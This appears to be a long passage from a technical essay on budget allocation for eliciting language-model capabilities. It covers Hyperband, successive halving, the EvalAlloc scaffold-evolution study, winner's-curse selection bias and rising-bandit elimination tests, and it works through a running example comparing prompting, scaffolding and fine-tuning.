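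Each bracket uses at most 405 units if every round trains its configurations from scratch, so the whole set uses at most 2,025, enough for 25 complete training runs. Hyperband instead starts 143 configurations and trains ten of them to the end. Bracket 4 discards two-thirds of its configurations after training each for one unit. Bracket 0 is ordinary random search, which draws configurations at random and trains each for the full 81 units before discarding any.

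Later methods keep this structure. BOHB uses a statistical model to choose promising configurations instead of drawing them at random. ASHA lets a configuration move up as soon as its score qualifies, without waiting for the rest of its round. This would suit an evaluation team whose runs finish at very different times.

### What Hyperband achieved

Li and colleagues compared Hyperband with random search and with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose each new configuration. Hyperband's speed-up was largest for image classifiers. With eight hyperparameters to tune on three image collections, it was over 20 times faster than random search. Its first result, after a tenth of the budget, was often as good as the final results of the other methods. On one of the three, however, a Bayesian method that also stopped poor runs early did better than Hyperband.

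The unit of effort can also be the amount of training data, as in another experiment by Li and colleagues, which tuned a different kind of image classifier. Hyperband found a good configuration in about 20 minutes, and the other methods did not match it on average in 12 hours. In those 20 minutes, Hyperband tried more than 250 configurations, while the other methods tried three. Li and colleagues reported that it was 70 times faster than random search and 30 times faster than Bayesian optimisation. Part of the speed-up arose because the classifier's training time grew with the square of the amount of data, which made trials on small samples unusually fast.

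The advantage disappeared on a collection of 117 data sets, where each method had one hour per data set. Random search with twice the budget ranked above every other method, including Hyperband, and nearly all differences in test error were within half a percentage point. Many of these models trained in a few seconds, so starting a run took a long time compared with the training time that early stopping could save. On the large data sets, each method could try only a handful of configurations in the hour. Elicitation has the same problem when every new fine-tuning method or scaffold takes days to set up before it can be scored.

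In most of the experiments, repeating the most aggressive bracket did better than running full Hyperband. Li and colleagues conclude that aggressive early stopping is generally safe for neural networks. The finding supports early elimination among configurations of one training procedure, which start from similar states and improve by the same process. None of the experiments compared a training run with a prompt or a scaffold, and none was designed to elicit a language model's capabilities.

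### The guarantee against equal allocation

For a version of Hyperband without a fixed limit $R$, Li and colleagues compare the budgets that different methods need. Suppose that after $t$ units the losses are within about $t^{-1/\alpha}$ of their final values, and that a random configuration has a chance of about $\Delta^\beta$ of finishing within $\Delta$ of the best possible loss. A large $\alpha$ means that curves settle slowly, and a large $\beta$ means that good configurations are rare. To finish within $\Delta$ of the best, the two approaches need budgets that grow as

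$$\text{equal allocation: } \Delta^{-(\alpha+\beta)} \qquad\qquad \text{Hyperband: } \Delta^{-\max(\alpha,\beta)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, that is 10,000 against 100. The constants and logarithms left out of these figures can be large, so the actual saving may be much smaller. Equal allocation pays for slow curves and rare configurations together, because it trains every bad configuration for as long as the good ones. Hyperband pays mainly for whichever of the two is worse.

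When the curves are unfavourable, bracket 0 limits how badly Hyperband can do. With $R=81$, about a fifth of the total budget goes to full training runs in this bracket. Hyperband should therefore do about as well as random search with a fifth of the budget, even if every other bracket discards its best configurations.

### Successive halving on the running example

The running example has three families and 30 units, so successive halving has two rounds of 15 units. In the first round, each family gets five units. Scaffolding then scores 47, prompting 41 and fine-tuning 30, so fine-tuning drops out. This version rounds half of three up and keeps two families, whereas the published pseudocode rounds down and would keep only scaffolding. In the second round, prompting and scaffolding get seven more units each, for a total of 12 each, and one unit is left over. Successive halving selects scaffolding,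 which has levelled off at 54, but the equal split reached 65.

One more unit per family in the first round would have changed the outcome. After six units each, scaffolding scores 50, fine-tuning 48 and prompting 41, so prompting drops out. Four more units for each of the other two bring fine-tuning to 65, for a total of 26 units instead of the equal split's 30. A minimum of six units per family would therefore have prevented the mistake. If only one family could survive the first cut, the minimum would be seven, because scaffolding still leads after six. The evaluator has to guess this minimum. The right guess saves four units, but a guess one unit too low lowers the final score by 11 points.

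The guarantees do not rule out this result. For the curves in the example, the sufficient budget is 96 units for successive halving and 24 for equal allocation. Jamieson and Talwalkar also prove a fallback guarantee that limits how far the chosen arm can fall short of the best one when the budget is too small. With 30 units, the limit for successive halving is 140 points on a scale that ends at 100, so it offers no protection. The limit for equal allocation is zero, because every family has levelled off after ten units.

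Hyperband would also try the safer allocation, but it needs a larger budget. With $R=10$ and $\eta=3$, it has three brackets of up to 30 units each. Bracket 0 gives three configurations ten units each. If those are the three families, this is the equal split, which reaches 65. All three brackets together can use 90 units, three times the evaluator's budget. The published version also starts with the most aggressive bracket, so a team that ran out of budget after 30 units would never reach bracket 0. The aggressive brackets start with nine and five configurations, so the team would need several versions of each family to fill them.

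Slow starters are a known problem in hyperparameter tuning too. Jamieson, in an introduction to the method also titled *Hyperband*, explains that it assumes the eventual winner will more likely than not rank in the top half early on. His counterexample is low learning rates, which tend to look worse after a few steps but may win after many. In the running example, fine-tuning's first few scores likewise contain almost no information about how good the finished model will be.

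### Which kinds of effort behave like training steps

Early elimination works when an arm's score after a little effort already reflects its final quality. This condition holds best when effort is measured in sampled tasks, because a prompt's average score after 20 random tasks is a noisy but unbiased estimate of its average after 2,000. A good prompt can score poorly early on only through sampling error, whose typical size is predictable.

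The method also suits fine-tuning, since it was built to allocate training steps. An evaluator with a working pipeline could start 27 combinations of learning rate and training data and stop most of them early. The score needs care, because a model's loss may fall steadily while the share of tasks it solves stays at zero. Ranking runs by solved tasks would then eliminate some at random. Runs with lower learning rates also need enough steps before the first cut to be compared fairly.

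Token limits are less reliable. An evaluator could test many scaffolds with short attempts and extend only the best. But a scaffold that makes the model plan and check its work uses tokens before it produces an answer, so it may rank low under a small limit and high under a large one. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem when a hyperparameter's best value depends on the amount of data. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the best maximum depth increases with the data, so a trial on a small sample favours a depth that is too small for the full dataset. They recommend rewriting such a setting so that it no longer depends on the resource. An evaluator could similarly give a scaffold's planning a fixed share of the token limit instead of a fixed number of tokens.

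These methods fit worst when the budget is measured in days spent building a pipeline. Scores rise slowly at first and may not settle, because a new idea can raise them after months without change. Work on one family can also affect the others, which breaks the assumption that an arm's progress does not depend on which other arms the team has worked on. For example, a prompt written for the scaffold may improve the plain prompting result, and a good scaffold can generate training data for fine-tuning. Rising bandits, which are methods for arms that improve with effort, address some of these problems by predicting each arm's future scores.

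A practical compromise is to apply successive halving only after the preparation is complete. The team would set aside part of the budget to get one working version of each family, then start comparing scores. In the running example, it would spend four units on the fine-tuning pipeline before starting to count, since the pipeline's score jumps from 12 to 30 with the fifth unit. The drawback is that the team uses budget to prepare every family, including those that turn out to be useless.

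### What happens when the budget ends

Successive halving ends with one arm because its schedule eliminates all the others. Hyperband returns the configuration with the lowest loss seen so far, and Li and colleagues recommend repeating it for as long as resources allow. Neither method includes a test of whether more effort would help. In the running example, successive halving finishes on schedule with a score of 54, and the evaluator could not tell from its output that 11 points are missing.

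Jamieson and Talwalkar explain why the method cannot supply such a test under their assumptions. They assume that each curve eventually settles, but they assume nothing about how fast. A curve that has been flat for a long time may still move, so the evaluator can never confirm that the chosen arm is the best or even close to it. Confirming this would require an additional assumption about how quickly the curves settle, and nobody has a well-founded figure for a fine-tuning pipeline.

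When the right budget is unknown, Jamieson and Talwalkar suggest running successive halving with a small budget and repeatedly doubling it. If the method needs a budget $B'$ to succeed, doubling uses at most about $2B'$, provided that each run continues from the work already done. The evaluator still has to decide when to stop doubling, and stopping once two runs in a row end with the same arm can be too early. In the running example, a budget of 15 units gives each family two units in the first round, drops fine-tuning and ends with scaffolding at 47. A budget of 30 also ends with scaffolding, at 54. Only with a budget of 60 does fine-tuning get ten units in the first round and win with 65.

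## Choosing among automatically generated agent scaffolds

Hyperband draws its configurations from a range the engineer sets beforehand. With scaffolds, a language model can write new candidates during the search, based on what worked before. The program that runs such a search, called an evolution framework, keeps an archive of earlier scaffolds and their scores. It prompts the model with some of them to get an improved version, tests the result and adds it to the archive. Each scaffold is an arm and a pull runs it on one task, so the results of early pulls influence which arms exist later.

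The evaluator therefore uses test results both to guide what the model writes next and to choose which scaffold to keep at the end. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, studied how to divide a testing budget between these two uses. Their method, EvalAlloc, tests scaffolds sparsely during the search and saves part of the budget for the final choice.

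### How EvalAlloc works

Luo and colleagues ran two evolution frameworks, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks. HotpotQA and DROP test question answering, HoVer tests fact-checking, and IFBench tests instruction following. Each search proposed 80 scaffolds, and they repeated every setting with three random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the scaffolds, and Qwen3.5-9B did the tasks inside them. For each benchmark, they used 300 development tasks to guide the search and choose the final scaffold, and about 300 separate test tasks only to score that scaffold. Testing all 80 scaffolds on every development task would take 24,000 runs.

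EvalAlloc has three stages.

1. Test the first ten working scaffolds on all 300 development tasks. Choose the 54 tasks whose results varied most from scaffold to scaffold as a shared core, and fit a statistical model that predicts a scaffold's missing results from the ones it has.
2. Test every later scaffold on the core and on six more tasks picked for that scaffold. Use the model to estimate its score on all 300, and pass the estimate to the evolution framework.
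3. After the last proposal, run successive halving, which repeatedly drops the weaker scaffolds, on the whole pool. The number of tasks grows from 30 to 60, 120 and 300, while the number of scaffolds kept falls from 30 to 15, 8 and 1. Reuse all earlier results, and run only what is missing.

If all 80 scaffolds work, the search takes 10 × 300 + 70 × 60 = 7,200 runs, or 30% of full testing. The final choice adds roughly another 16%.

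The core leaves out tasks that nearly all early scaffolds passed or nearly all failed, because such tasks do little to distinguish better scaffolds from worse ones. This saves many runs, but the search may miss some capabilities. If all ten early scaffolds fail a task, it will probably not enter the core, and a later scaffold that can solve it gets no credit during the search. The final stage gives that scaffold another chance, but at first on only 30 randomly chosen tasks.

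### What EvalAlloc achieved

The table gives the average test score (out of 100) over the four benchmarks and the number of runs as a percentage of full testing. Scaffolds that crash use no runs, so even testing every scaffold fully can take less than 100%.

| Testing strategy | ShinkaEvolve score | Runs | AdaEvolve score | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, keep the last working scaffold | 50.4 | 0% | 59.1 | 0% |
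| Successive halving at the end only | 67.8 | 22% | 64.0 | 23% |
| Random half of the tasks | 69.1 | 42% | 68.9 | 49% |
| A fifth of the tasks, then all for the most promising | 69.5 | 47% | 70.1 | 56% |
| All tasks | 69.7 | 84% | 70.9 | 99% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8 | 44% | 72.3 | 46% |

EvalAlloc used about half as many runs as full testing and had a slightly higher average in all eight combinations of benchmark and framework. But its lead over full testing was only 1.1 and 1.4 points, and results varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points for EvalAlloc on HoVer with ShinkaEvolve. The experiment is good evidence that an evaluator can halve the testing without losing much, but only weak evidence that doing so improves the result.

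Token savings varied more. EvalAlloc used 65% as many tokens as full testing with ShinkaEvolve and 45% as many with AdaEvolve, where one unusually long search inflated full testing's token count. Better scaffolds tended to use more tokens per task, so a method that concentrates on them makes fewer but longer runs.

Luo and colleagues also removed parts of EvalAlloc one at a time, using ShinkaEvolve. Replacing the informative tasks with random ones lowered the average by 2.9 points, skipping the final selection lowered it by 1.7, and removing the statistical model lowered it by 1.2. The model's value is the least certain, because scores rose on two of the four benchmarks without it. The gap between the first two rows of the table is stronger evidence for the final selection. Even when the search had received no feedback, testing the finished pool raised the average by 17 points with ShinkaEvolve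 and 5 with AdaEvolve.

### Why scaffolds should face the same tasks

Let $Y_a$ and $Y_b$ be the results of scaffolds $a$ and $b$ on a random task. The variance of their difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how far the results rise and fall together. Averaging over $k$ independently drawn tasks divides this by $k$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y_a-\bar Y_b)=\frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(Y_a,Y_b)}{k}$$

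If each scaffold gets its own tasks, the covariance term disappears. Scaffolds from one search are usually variations on the same program and succeed on mostly the same tasks, so their covariance is positive and testing them on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise.

Suppose two scaffolds each succeed on 60% of tasks and get different results on 10%. Each scaffold's result on a single task has a variance of 0.24. If each scaffold is tested on a separate set of 60 tasks, the standard deviation of the difference between their measured success rates is $\sqrt{0.48/60}$, or 8.9 percentage points. If both are tested on the same 60 tasks, it is $\sqrt{0.10/60}$, or 4.1 points. Matching this precision with separate tasks would take 288 tasks per scaffold.

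Luo and colleagues checked the benefit by replaying 24 searches in which they had tested every scaffold fully, this time using only 60 results for each scaffold after the tenth. Among pairs whose full scores were within 3 points of each other, they ordered 73% correctly using shared informative tasks, 67% using informative tasks that differed between scaffolds, and 63% using independent random tasks, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The finalists need more testing because even the best method misjudged more than a quarter of these close pairs.

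### Different kinds of arms

Other search methods use arms that are not single scaffolds. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scaffold and treats each combination of models that fills its roles as an arm. With nine models and two roles, a planner and a solver, there are 81 arms. Because all of them are known at the start, the problem is the same as choosing from a list of prompts, and UCB-E, the upper-confidence-bound method described earlier for prompts, works well. On HotpotQA, it found combinations that averaged 73.5% accuracy after testing a fifth of the combination-question pairs, compared with 74.3% for the best combination in an exhaustive search.

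That best combination paired the cheapest planner, Ministral 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 as solver. Using Opus for both roles scored only 32%, because as planner it tended to answer the question itself without calling the solver, which had the search tools. A team that used its strongest model in every role would have badly underestimated what the scaffold could do.

*Fusion Is the New Mutation* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents DAGO, a method that treats each set of five existing scaffolds as an arm. To pull an arm, DAGO has a language model merge the five scaffolds into a new one, then runs the new scaffold three times on the development set. Its average score is the reward, and it can be used in later mergers. Ten initial scaffolds allow 252 sets of five, and by the thirtieth merger there are 575,757. That is too many arms to pull each one several times, so DAGO predicts an arm's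 reward from embeddings of the five scaffolds' code and prompts, and adds a bonus for arms unlike those already tried.

On six benchmarks, DAGO averaged 81.7, compared with 80.3 for AFlow, an earlier method with the same limit of 100 passes over the development set. Choosing arms at random lowered DAGO's scores by 1.3 to 3.1 points on the five benchmarks where Shang and colleagues tested this. They ran each chosen scaffold three times on the test set but did not repeat the searches, so part of either difference may be due to chance.

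Both methods return one scaffold setup for the whole benchmark. *CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a pool of scaffolds and trains a bandit to choose one for each question. If different scaffolds suit different questions, this can score higher than any single scaffold in the pool.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose 16 scaffolds all have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on its own random sample of 100 tasks. Each score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 16 independent normal values lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best development score will average about 59%. The winning scaffold is no better than the others, so its score on 100 fresh tasks will average 50%.

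The evaluator needs to test the winner on tasks that played no part in the selection. Rerunning it on the original tasks would not remove the bias, because that sample still contains the tasks that happened to suit that scaffold. Testing all 16 scaffolds on the fresh tasks and reporting the highest score would reintroduce the same bias.

Testing all 16 scaffolds on the same tasks reduces the bias but does not remove it. If any two scaffolds get different results on only 10% of tasks, most of the luck is common to all of them and does not affect which one scores highest. The expected overstatement then falls from 9 points to about 4.

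Real scaffolds differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If true success rates have a standard deviation of $s$ and each score has its own independent error with standard deviation $e$, the best of $K$ candidates is overstated by an average of

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

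where $\kappa_K$ is the expected highest of $K$ standard normal values, 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Take 16 scaffolds with an average true rate of 50%, and let $s$ and $e$ both be 5 points. On average the winner scores 62.5, its true rate is 56.3, and the best of the 16 has a true rate of 58.9. The evaluator reports a score that is 6 points too high for a scaffold that is nearly 3 points worse than another one in the pool. Noisy selection can thus exaggerate a model's capability and waste some of it at the same time.

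Hu and Tang measured the bias in searches where a model rewrites its own prompt, proposing four versions at a time and always reusing the same development tasks. The final development score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on separate tasks when the search used 16 development tasks, and 1 to 5 points above when it used 256. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found the same problem in searches over scaffolds for competition mathematics. Each automated search picked a scaffold that did worse on the test set than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The chosen scaffolds' development scores also fell when Gideoni and colleagues ran them ten more times.

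Generating more candidates can make the final choice worse. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a pool of 114 independently generated solutions to a genomics problem, one of which did extremely well on a small development benchmark but badly on the full one. As the selection drew on more solutions, it picked that one more often and the winner's true score fell. In another pool, which had no such solution, the winner's true score rose and then levelled off.

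### False progress and false plateaus

Evaluators often decide when to stop by watching the best score so far. Selection bias can keep this score rising after the search has stopped making progress. If every new scaffold has a true success rate of 50% and is tested on its own 100 tasks, the best development score will average 55% after four scaffolds, 59% after 16 and 62% after 80. An evaluator who waits for the score to level off would keep spending the budget on scaffolds that are no better than the first.

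The bias can also make a plateau appear too early. Suppose the current leader has a true rate of 50% but was lucky and scored 59%. A new scaffold with a true rate of 55% has about a 21% chance of beating that score. If the next five scaffolds are all this good, there is a 30% chance that none takes the lead. A rule that ends the search after five proposals without a new best would then stop, even though all five were better than the leader.

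Hu and Tang use the term "lock-in" for cases where a lucky leader is protected from replacement. In their searches, a version that replaced an already selected leader overstated its gain by less than their model for fresh tasks predicted, as lock-in would produce. But they did not show that lock-in caused many missed improvements. Most later rewrites were worse than the version they would have replaced, and drawing new tasks for every round did not improve the final result in the one setting where they tried it.

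DAGO's stopping rule can end the search too early or too late. After at least 20 mergers, DAGO stops if the latest five scores show no relative improvement. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the development set has only 33 tasks, so one extra success in one of a child's three runs raises its score by about one percentage point.

A safer check is to occasionally run the starting scaffold and the current leader on tasks the search has never used, and to track the difference between their scores. Hu and Tang found that 64 such tasks were enough to remove the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A check of this size can therefore expose a large false gain but is too noisy to show whether a search has stopped improving or is still gaining a point or two.

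### When the generator can always propose another scaffold

AgentOpt's list has 81 combinations, and an evaluator who has tested them all thoroughly is finished. A scaffold generator can keep producing new scaffolds, and a certificate for the best of 80 would not cover the eighty-first. Shang and colleagues make a related point about DAGO. They split its losses into those from choosing badly among the proposed arms and those from never proposing a good one, and better selection can reduce only the first kind.

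The evaluator can aim for the narrower claim that more proposals from the same generator would probably add little. The quantile guarantees for random search can support this claim if the model writes each scaffold independently. In an evolutionary search, each proposal depends on earlier ones, so the earlier scaffolds are not a random sample of what later ones will be like. Luo and colleagues found that most improvement came early in their searches, which suggests diminishing returns, but they stopped every search at 80 proposals.

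Even a real plateau may come from the generator rather than the model being tested. Gideoni and colleagues show how this can happen in a different kind of search, where language models write programs to find better mathematical bounds. On one problem, two simple sampling methods and the more elaborate ShinkaEvolve all reached a bound of 0.3521, where lower is better. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. The first bound was therefore not a true limit, although the agreement among three methods had looked like strong evidence of one.

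For scaffolds, the equivalent is to change what the generator can build. The evaluator might use a different model to write the scaffolds, start from a different program, supply new tools, or add advice from someone who knows the task. If one of these changes raises the score on fresh tasks, the earlier plateau came from the limits of the old generator. If several changes fail, the case for stopping is stronger, though it still depends on which changes the evaluator thought to try.

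The same budget could also pay for more attempts with a simple scaffold. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that evolving the scaffold for a set of terminal tasks gained little on held-out tasks and did no better than rerunning the agent at equal cost. On long games, evolution did beat a search baseline. An evaluator should therefore try repeated attempts with a simple scaffold before concluding from a flat curve that scaffolding has been tried enough. If repeated attempts or a majority vote score higher than the evolved scaffold, the search has levelled off below what the model can already achieve.

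## Choosing among whole families whose results improve with effort

An evaluator who has to divide effort among prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning faces a problem familiar from automated machine learning. Someone who wants to predict which customers will cancel a contract can use decision trees, neural networks or a dozen other algorithms, each with its own hyperparameters. They need to choose one and tune it, but they can't tell how good an algorithm is until they tune it. Researchers call this problem combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH.

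An algorithm family in CASH corresponds to a technique family in elicitation. A tuning trial, which trains and scores a model with new settings, corresponds to a unit of effort. In both problems, the best score so far rises with effort, at a different speed for each family, and only the best result at the end counts. The match is weakest at the start, because a machine-learning library can run any of its algorithms with default settings on the first trial, while a fine-tuning pipeline may produce nothing useful for days.

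### The elimination test

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits*, treat each algorithm family as an arm. Pulling an arm gives that family's tuning program one more trial, and the reward $r(n)$ is the family's best score after $n$ trials. When they tuned six algorithms for 200 trials each and averaged 50 runs, the scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. They therefore assume that $r(n)$ has diminishing returns (is concave), meaning that no trial adds more than the one before it.

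Under this assumption, the latest gain limits all later ones. If a family received all $T$ trials in the budget, its final score could be at most

$$r(n) + (T-n)\,\big(r(n)-r(n-1)\big)$$

or the highest possible score, if that is lower. The method gives every remaining family one trial per round. It drops a family once this upper bound is no higher than another family's present score, and the last family left gets the rest of the budget.

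A single run is bumpier than an average of 50. The best score often stays flat for several trials and then jumps, so the latest gain is often zero, and the test would drop a trailing family after one unlucky trial. Li and colleagues therefore suggest using the average gain over the last $C$ trials:

$$\frac{r(n)-r(n-C)}{C}$$

They set $C$ to 7 in their experiments. A trailing family then survives a few trials without progress, but not seven in a row.

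### When the test beats an equal split

Suppose there are $K$ families, and let $\gamma$ be the number of trials each must receive before the test can separate the best family from the rival that takes longest to rule out. The rivals together use at most $(K-1)\gamma$ trials. Li and colleagues prove that the final score falls short of what the best family would have reached with the whole budget by at most the amount it would have gained from its last $(K-1)\gamma$ trials. (Their printed formula has $n$ in place of $K$, apparently by mistake.) If the best family has levelled off before those last trials, the shortfall is zero.

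An equal split gives each family $T/K$ trials. The published condition for doing at least as well as an equal split is $\gamma \le (KT-T)/(K(K-1))$, which simplifies to $\gamma \le T/K$. With three families and 30 trials, the test must therefore reach a decision within ten trials per family.

Li and colleagues compared the method with two Bayesian optimisers and three standard bandit methods on 30 datasets, using 16 algorithms, 78 hyperparameters and 500 trials per run. It had the highest validation accuracy on 26 datasets and the highest test accuracy on 20. Most of the validation leads were under half a percentage point.

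Li and colleagues also compare their method with an equal split on a dataset called PC4, which is the more useful comparison for an evaluator. With all 16 algorithms, their method reached a validation accuracy of 95.0%, and the equal split reached 93.4%. Their method had dropped 13 algorithms after a fifth of the trials and spent nearly half of the budget on the best one. With two algorithms, the scores were 95.0% and 94.7%. Choosing among three technique families is closer to the two-algorithm case, where an equal split wastes little.

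On ten datasets, the method also beat an earlier algorithm that assumes the same kind of curve but maximises total reward. The largest gap was seven points. This supports judging a method by its best result when that is what the user will keep.

A second version of the test handles trials that take different amounts of time. It estimates the number of remaining trials by dividing the time left by the family's average time per trial. Given two hours per dataset, this version beat three established AutoML programs on 11 of 12 datasets. An evaluator could use it when some techniques take longer to try than others, once the team has completed enough training runs to know their average time.

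### The test on the running example

The table applies the basic test, with $T=30$ and a maximum score of 100. Each cell gives the family's current score and then its upper bound.

| Units spent on each remaining family | Prompting | Scaffolding | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36, 100 | 32, 100 | 10, 10 |
| 4 | 40, 66 | 43, 100 | dropped |
| 5 | 41, 66 | 47, 100 | |
| 6 | 41, 41 | 50, 100 | |

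The test correctly drops prompting. Prompting's sixth unit adds nothing, so its bound falls to 41, below scaffolding's current score of 50. But the test has already dropped fine-tuning after two units, because fine-tuning's score stayed at 10 and the formula projects that flat stretch over the whole budget. Scaffolding receives the remaining 16 units and finishes at 54, which is 11 points below the equal split.

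Averaging the gain over three units does not help. The first such average is available after four units, when fine-tuning has gained two points in three units. Fine-tuning's bound is then $12 + 26 \times \tfrac{2}{3}$, or about 29, which is below the 43 that scaffolding already scores. According to Li and colleagues, averaging is safe if the real curve approaches an idealised concave curve fast enough, but no concave curve meets that condition here.

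Averaging over four units keeps fine-tuning from being eliminated, because the first check then comes after the fifth unit, when the pipeline has started to work and the score has jumped to 30. Fine-tuning later reaches 65. However, as with the first round of successive halving, the evaluator could not choose the right length without knowing how long the set-up would take.

Finishing the set-up before comparing scores works here too, as it did for successive halving. The team spends four units on the fine-tuning pipeline and starts the test with the other 26. Fine-tuning's scores are now 30, 48, 58, 62, 64 and 65, and all three curves have diminishing returns. The test drops prompting after four counted units and scaffolding after ten, and it finishes with a score of 65.

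This takes 28 units in total, only two fewer than the equal split. Fine-tuning had already reached 65 after 20 units. The other eight went into ruling out scaffolding, because the bound assumes that scaffolding could keep gaining a point per unit for the rest of the budget. Showing that a family cannot win may therefore take longer than reaching the winning score.

### Adding noise

The test treats each score as exact. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) allows for random error by comparing the averages of groups of recent scores. If a family's last four scores average 53 and the four before them average 49, the estimated gain is one point per pull. Longer groups reduce the noise but include older scores that no longer describe the family, so the group length grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

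Projecting a gain into the future also magnifies its error. If the estimate is off by one point per pull, a projection over 20 more pulls is off by 20 points. Metelli and colleagues add an allowance for this uncertainty and pull the arm with the highest resulting estimate. They aim to maximize total reward, but *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach to identify the best arm under a fixed budget.

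Mussi and colleagues propose two methods. R-UCBE uses the optimistic projection. R-SR instead drops the arm with the lowest recent average at the end of each phase, on a schedule set by the budget, and makes no projection. The guarantees for both methods assume diminishing returns.

On the running example, R-SR happens to succeed. With 30 units and three families, its first phase gives each family seven units, and the recent average is just the latest score. Prompting scores 41, scaffolding 52 and fine-tuning 58, so R-SR drops prompting. After 11 units each, fine-tuning beats scaffolding by 65 to 54, and the run has used 29 units in total. With a budget of 23, the first phase would give each family only five units, and R-SR would drop fine-tuning. Its guarantee does not cover a curve like fine-tuning's, so the success here depends on the length of the first phase.

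Mussi and colleagues tested the methods on classifiers that learn to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. One classifier was best at budgets of 500 and 1,000 pulls, and another was best at the nine larger budgets they tried, up to 30,000. R-UCBE picked the best classifier at 9 of the 11 budgets and R-SR at 5. Splitting the budget equally picked it at 2 budgets when the choice was based on the average of all past scores, and at 4 when it was based on recent scores. Each result came from a single run, so the difference between 4 and 5 means little. An evaluator who splits the budget equally should at least judge each family by its recent scores.

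R-UCBE is more sensitive to noise than R-SR. In simulations with five arms, it began to deteriorate when the standard deviation of a score reached 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A success rate near 50%, measured on 100 random tasks, has about that much noise. But R-SR needed more than 1,000 pulls to become reliable in the main simulation, far more than an evaluator with 30 units of effort can make.

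Even without noise, a method needs some minimum budget, because it must pull each losing arm until the arm clearly cannot catch up. Mussi and colleagues prove this for arms whose $n$-th gain shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-\beta}$. In the hardest cases, the number of pulls needed for a rival that trails by $\Delta$ grows as $\Delta^{-1/(\beta-1)}$. Halving the gap therefore doubles the number of pulls if $\beta$ is 2 and quadruples it if $\beta$ is 1.5. The exact theorem mostly concerns problems with many more than three arms, but slow curves cause the same difficulty among a few.

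### Without diminishing returns

Metelli and colleagues show that the assumption is essential. If scores can rise in any pattern, every method has some case where its regret grows in proportion to the budget. A family that looks weak may stay weak or jump later, and its early scores can be identical either way, so an evaluator may waste effort by staying with it or miss the jump by abandoning it.

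Mussi and colleagues prove a matching result for naming the best arm. Suppose one arm's average score is always 0.75. The other's is 0.5, except that in one of two versions of the problem it jumps to 1 on the last pull the budget allows. An evaluator can see a difference between the versions only by spending the whole budget on the second arm. However large the budget, any method names the wrong arm in at least one version with probability at least $\tfrac14 e^{-1/8}$, or about 22%.

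This example is extreme, since few pipelines start working on the last day of a project, but it shows that an evaluator has to assume something about slow starters, because the scores alone cannot rule them out. The assumption can also fail after set-up. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) notes that pass/fail scoring can produce curves with steps or an S shape. An agent that must complete five stages to pass a task gets no credit for learning the first four.

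Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2025), in *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, assume a limit on how many pulls it takes for the best arm's results to stand out, rather than assuming diminishing returns. Their methods pull every arm a set number of times before using Thompson sampling, and they do well if that number is large enough. The paper also proves that any method with a guarantee for all such problems must pull every arm a number of times proportional to the limit.

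Their aim is total reward, which makes the limit much higher than an evaluator needs. In the running example, fine-tuning would average 55.7 over 30 units and scaffolding 50.9. Fine-tuning's running average passes 50.9 only after 20 units because its low early scores still count, and giving each family 20 units would take twice the budget. An evaluator who cares only about the highest score needs just seven units of fine-tuning to pass scaffolding's final score of 54, and giving every family seven units would take 21.

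Methods built for rising arms may be unnecessary when the best arm is clear early. Fiandri and colleagues found that ordinary Thompson sampling achieved a higher total reward than these methods on the same film-review data.

Other recent work mostly keeps the assumption of diminishing returns and improves the guarantees. *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* (2026) still requires concave curves. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) uses earlier problems of the same kind to tune its method to how sharply the curves bend. MaxUCB, another method for CASH, models the scores of individual trials instead of a rising curve.

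Learning from earlier problems seems the most promising idea for elicitation. A team that has fine-tuned several models could look up how many days each pipeline took to produce a first useful score and set the minimum effort accordingly. The team would need consistent records, and a new model or training method might still take longer than any before it.

### As a rule for having tried enough

The elimination test lets a reviewer check a team's claim that it has tried a family enough, using only the family's recent scores, the units spent on it, the total budget and the leading score. If the team sets the formula and the length of the averaging window in advance, it cannot quietly drop a family because the work is tedious.

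The claim applies only to the stated budget. After four units, prompting's bound is 66 with a budget of 30, but 46 with a budget of 10. A family that the test correctly drops in a three-week evaluation could still win in a three-month one. Someone misusing the model may have more time than the evaluator.

Selection bias can also inflate the leading score, so the team should rerun the leader on fresh development tasks before it drops a family.

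A reviewer can check part of the diminishing-returns assumption too. If a family's gains grow from one unit to the next by more than noise would explain, the assumption is false for that family and its upper bound is invalid. In the running example, fine-tuning's gain rises from zero in the second unit to one point in the third. But a team applying the test drops fine-tuning after the second unit, so it never collects the score that would reveal the mistake. This is another reason to finish the set-up first. The team should also record as untested any family that never reached a working version.

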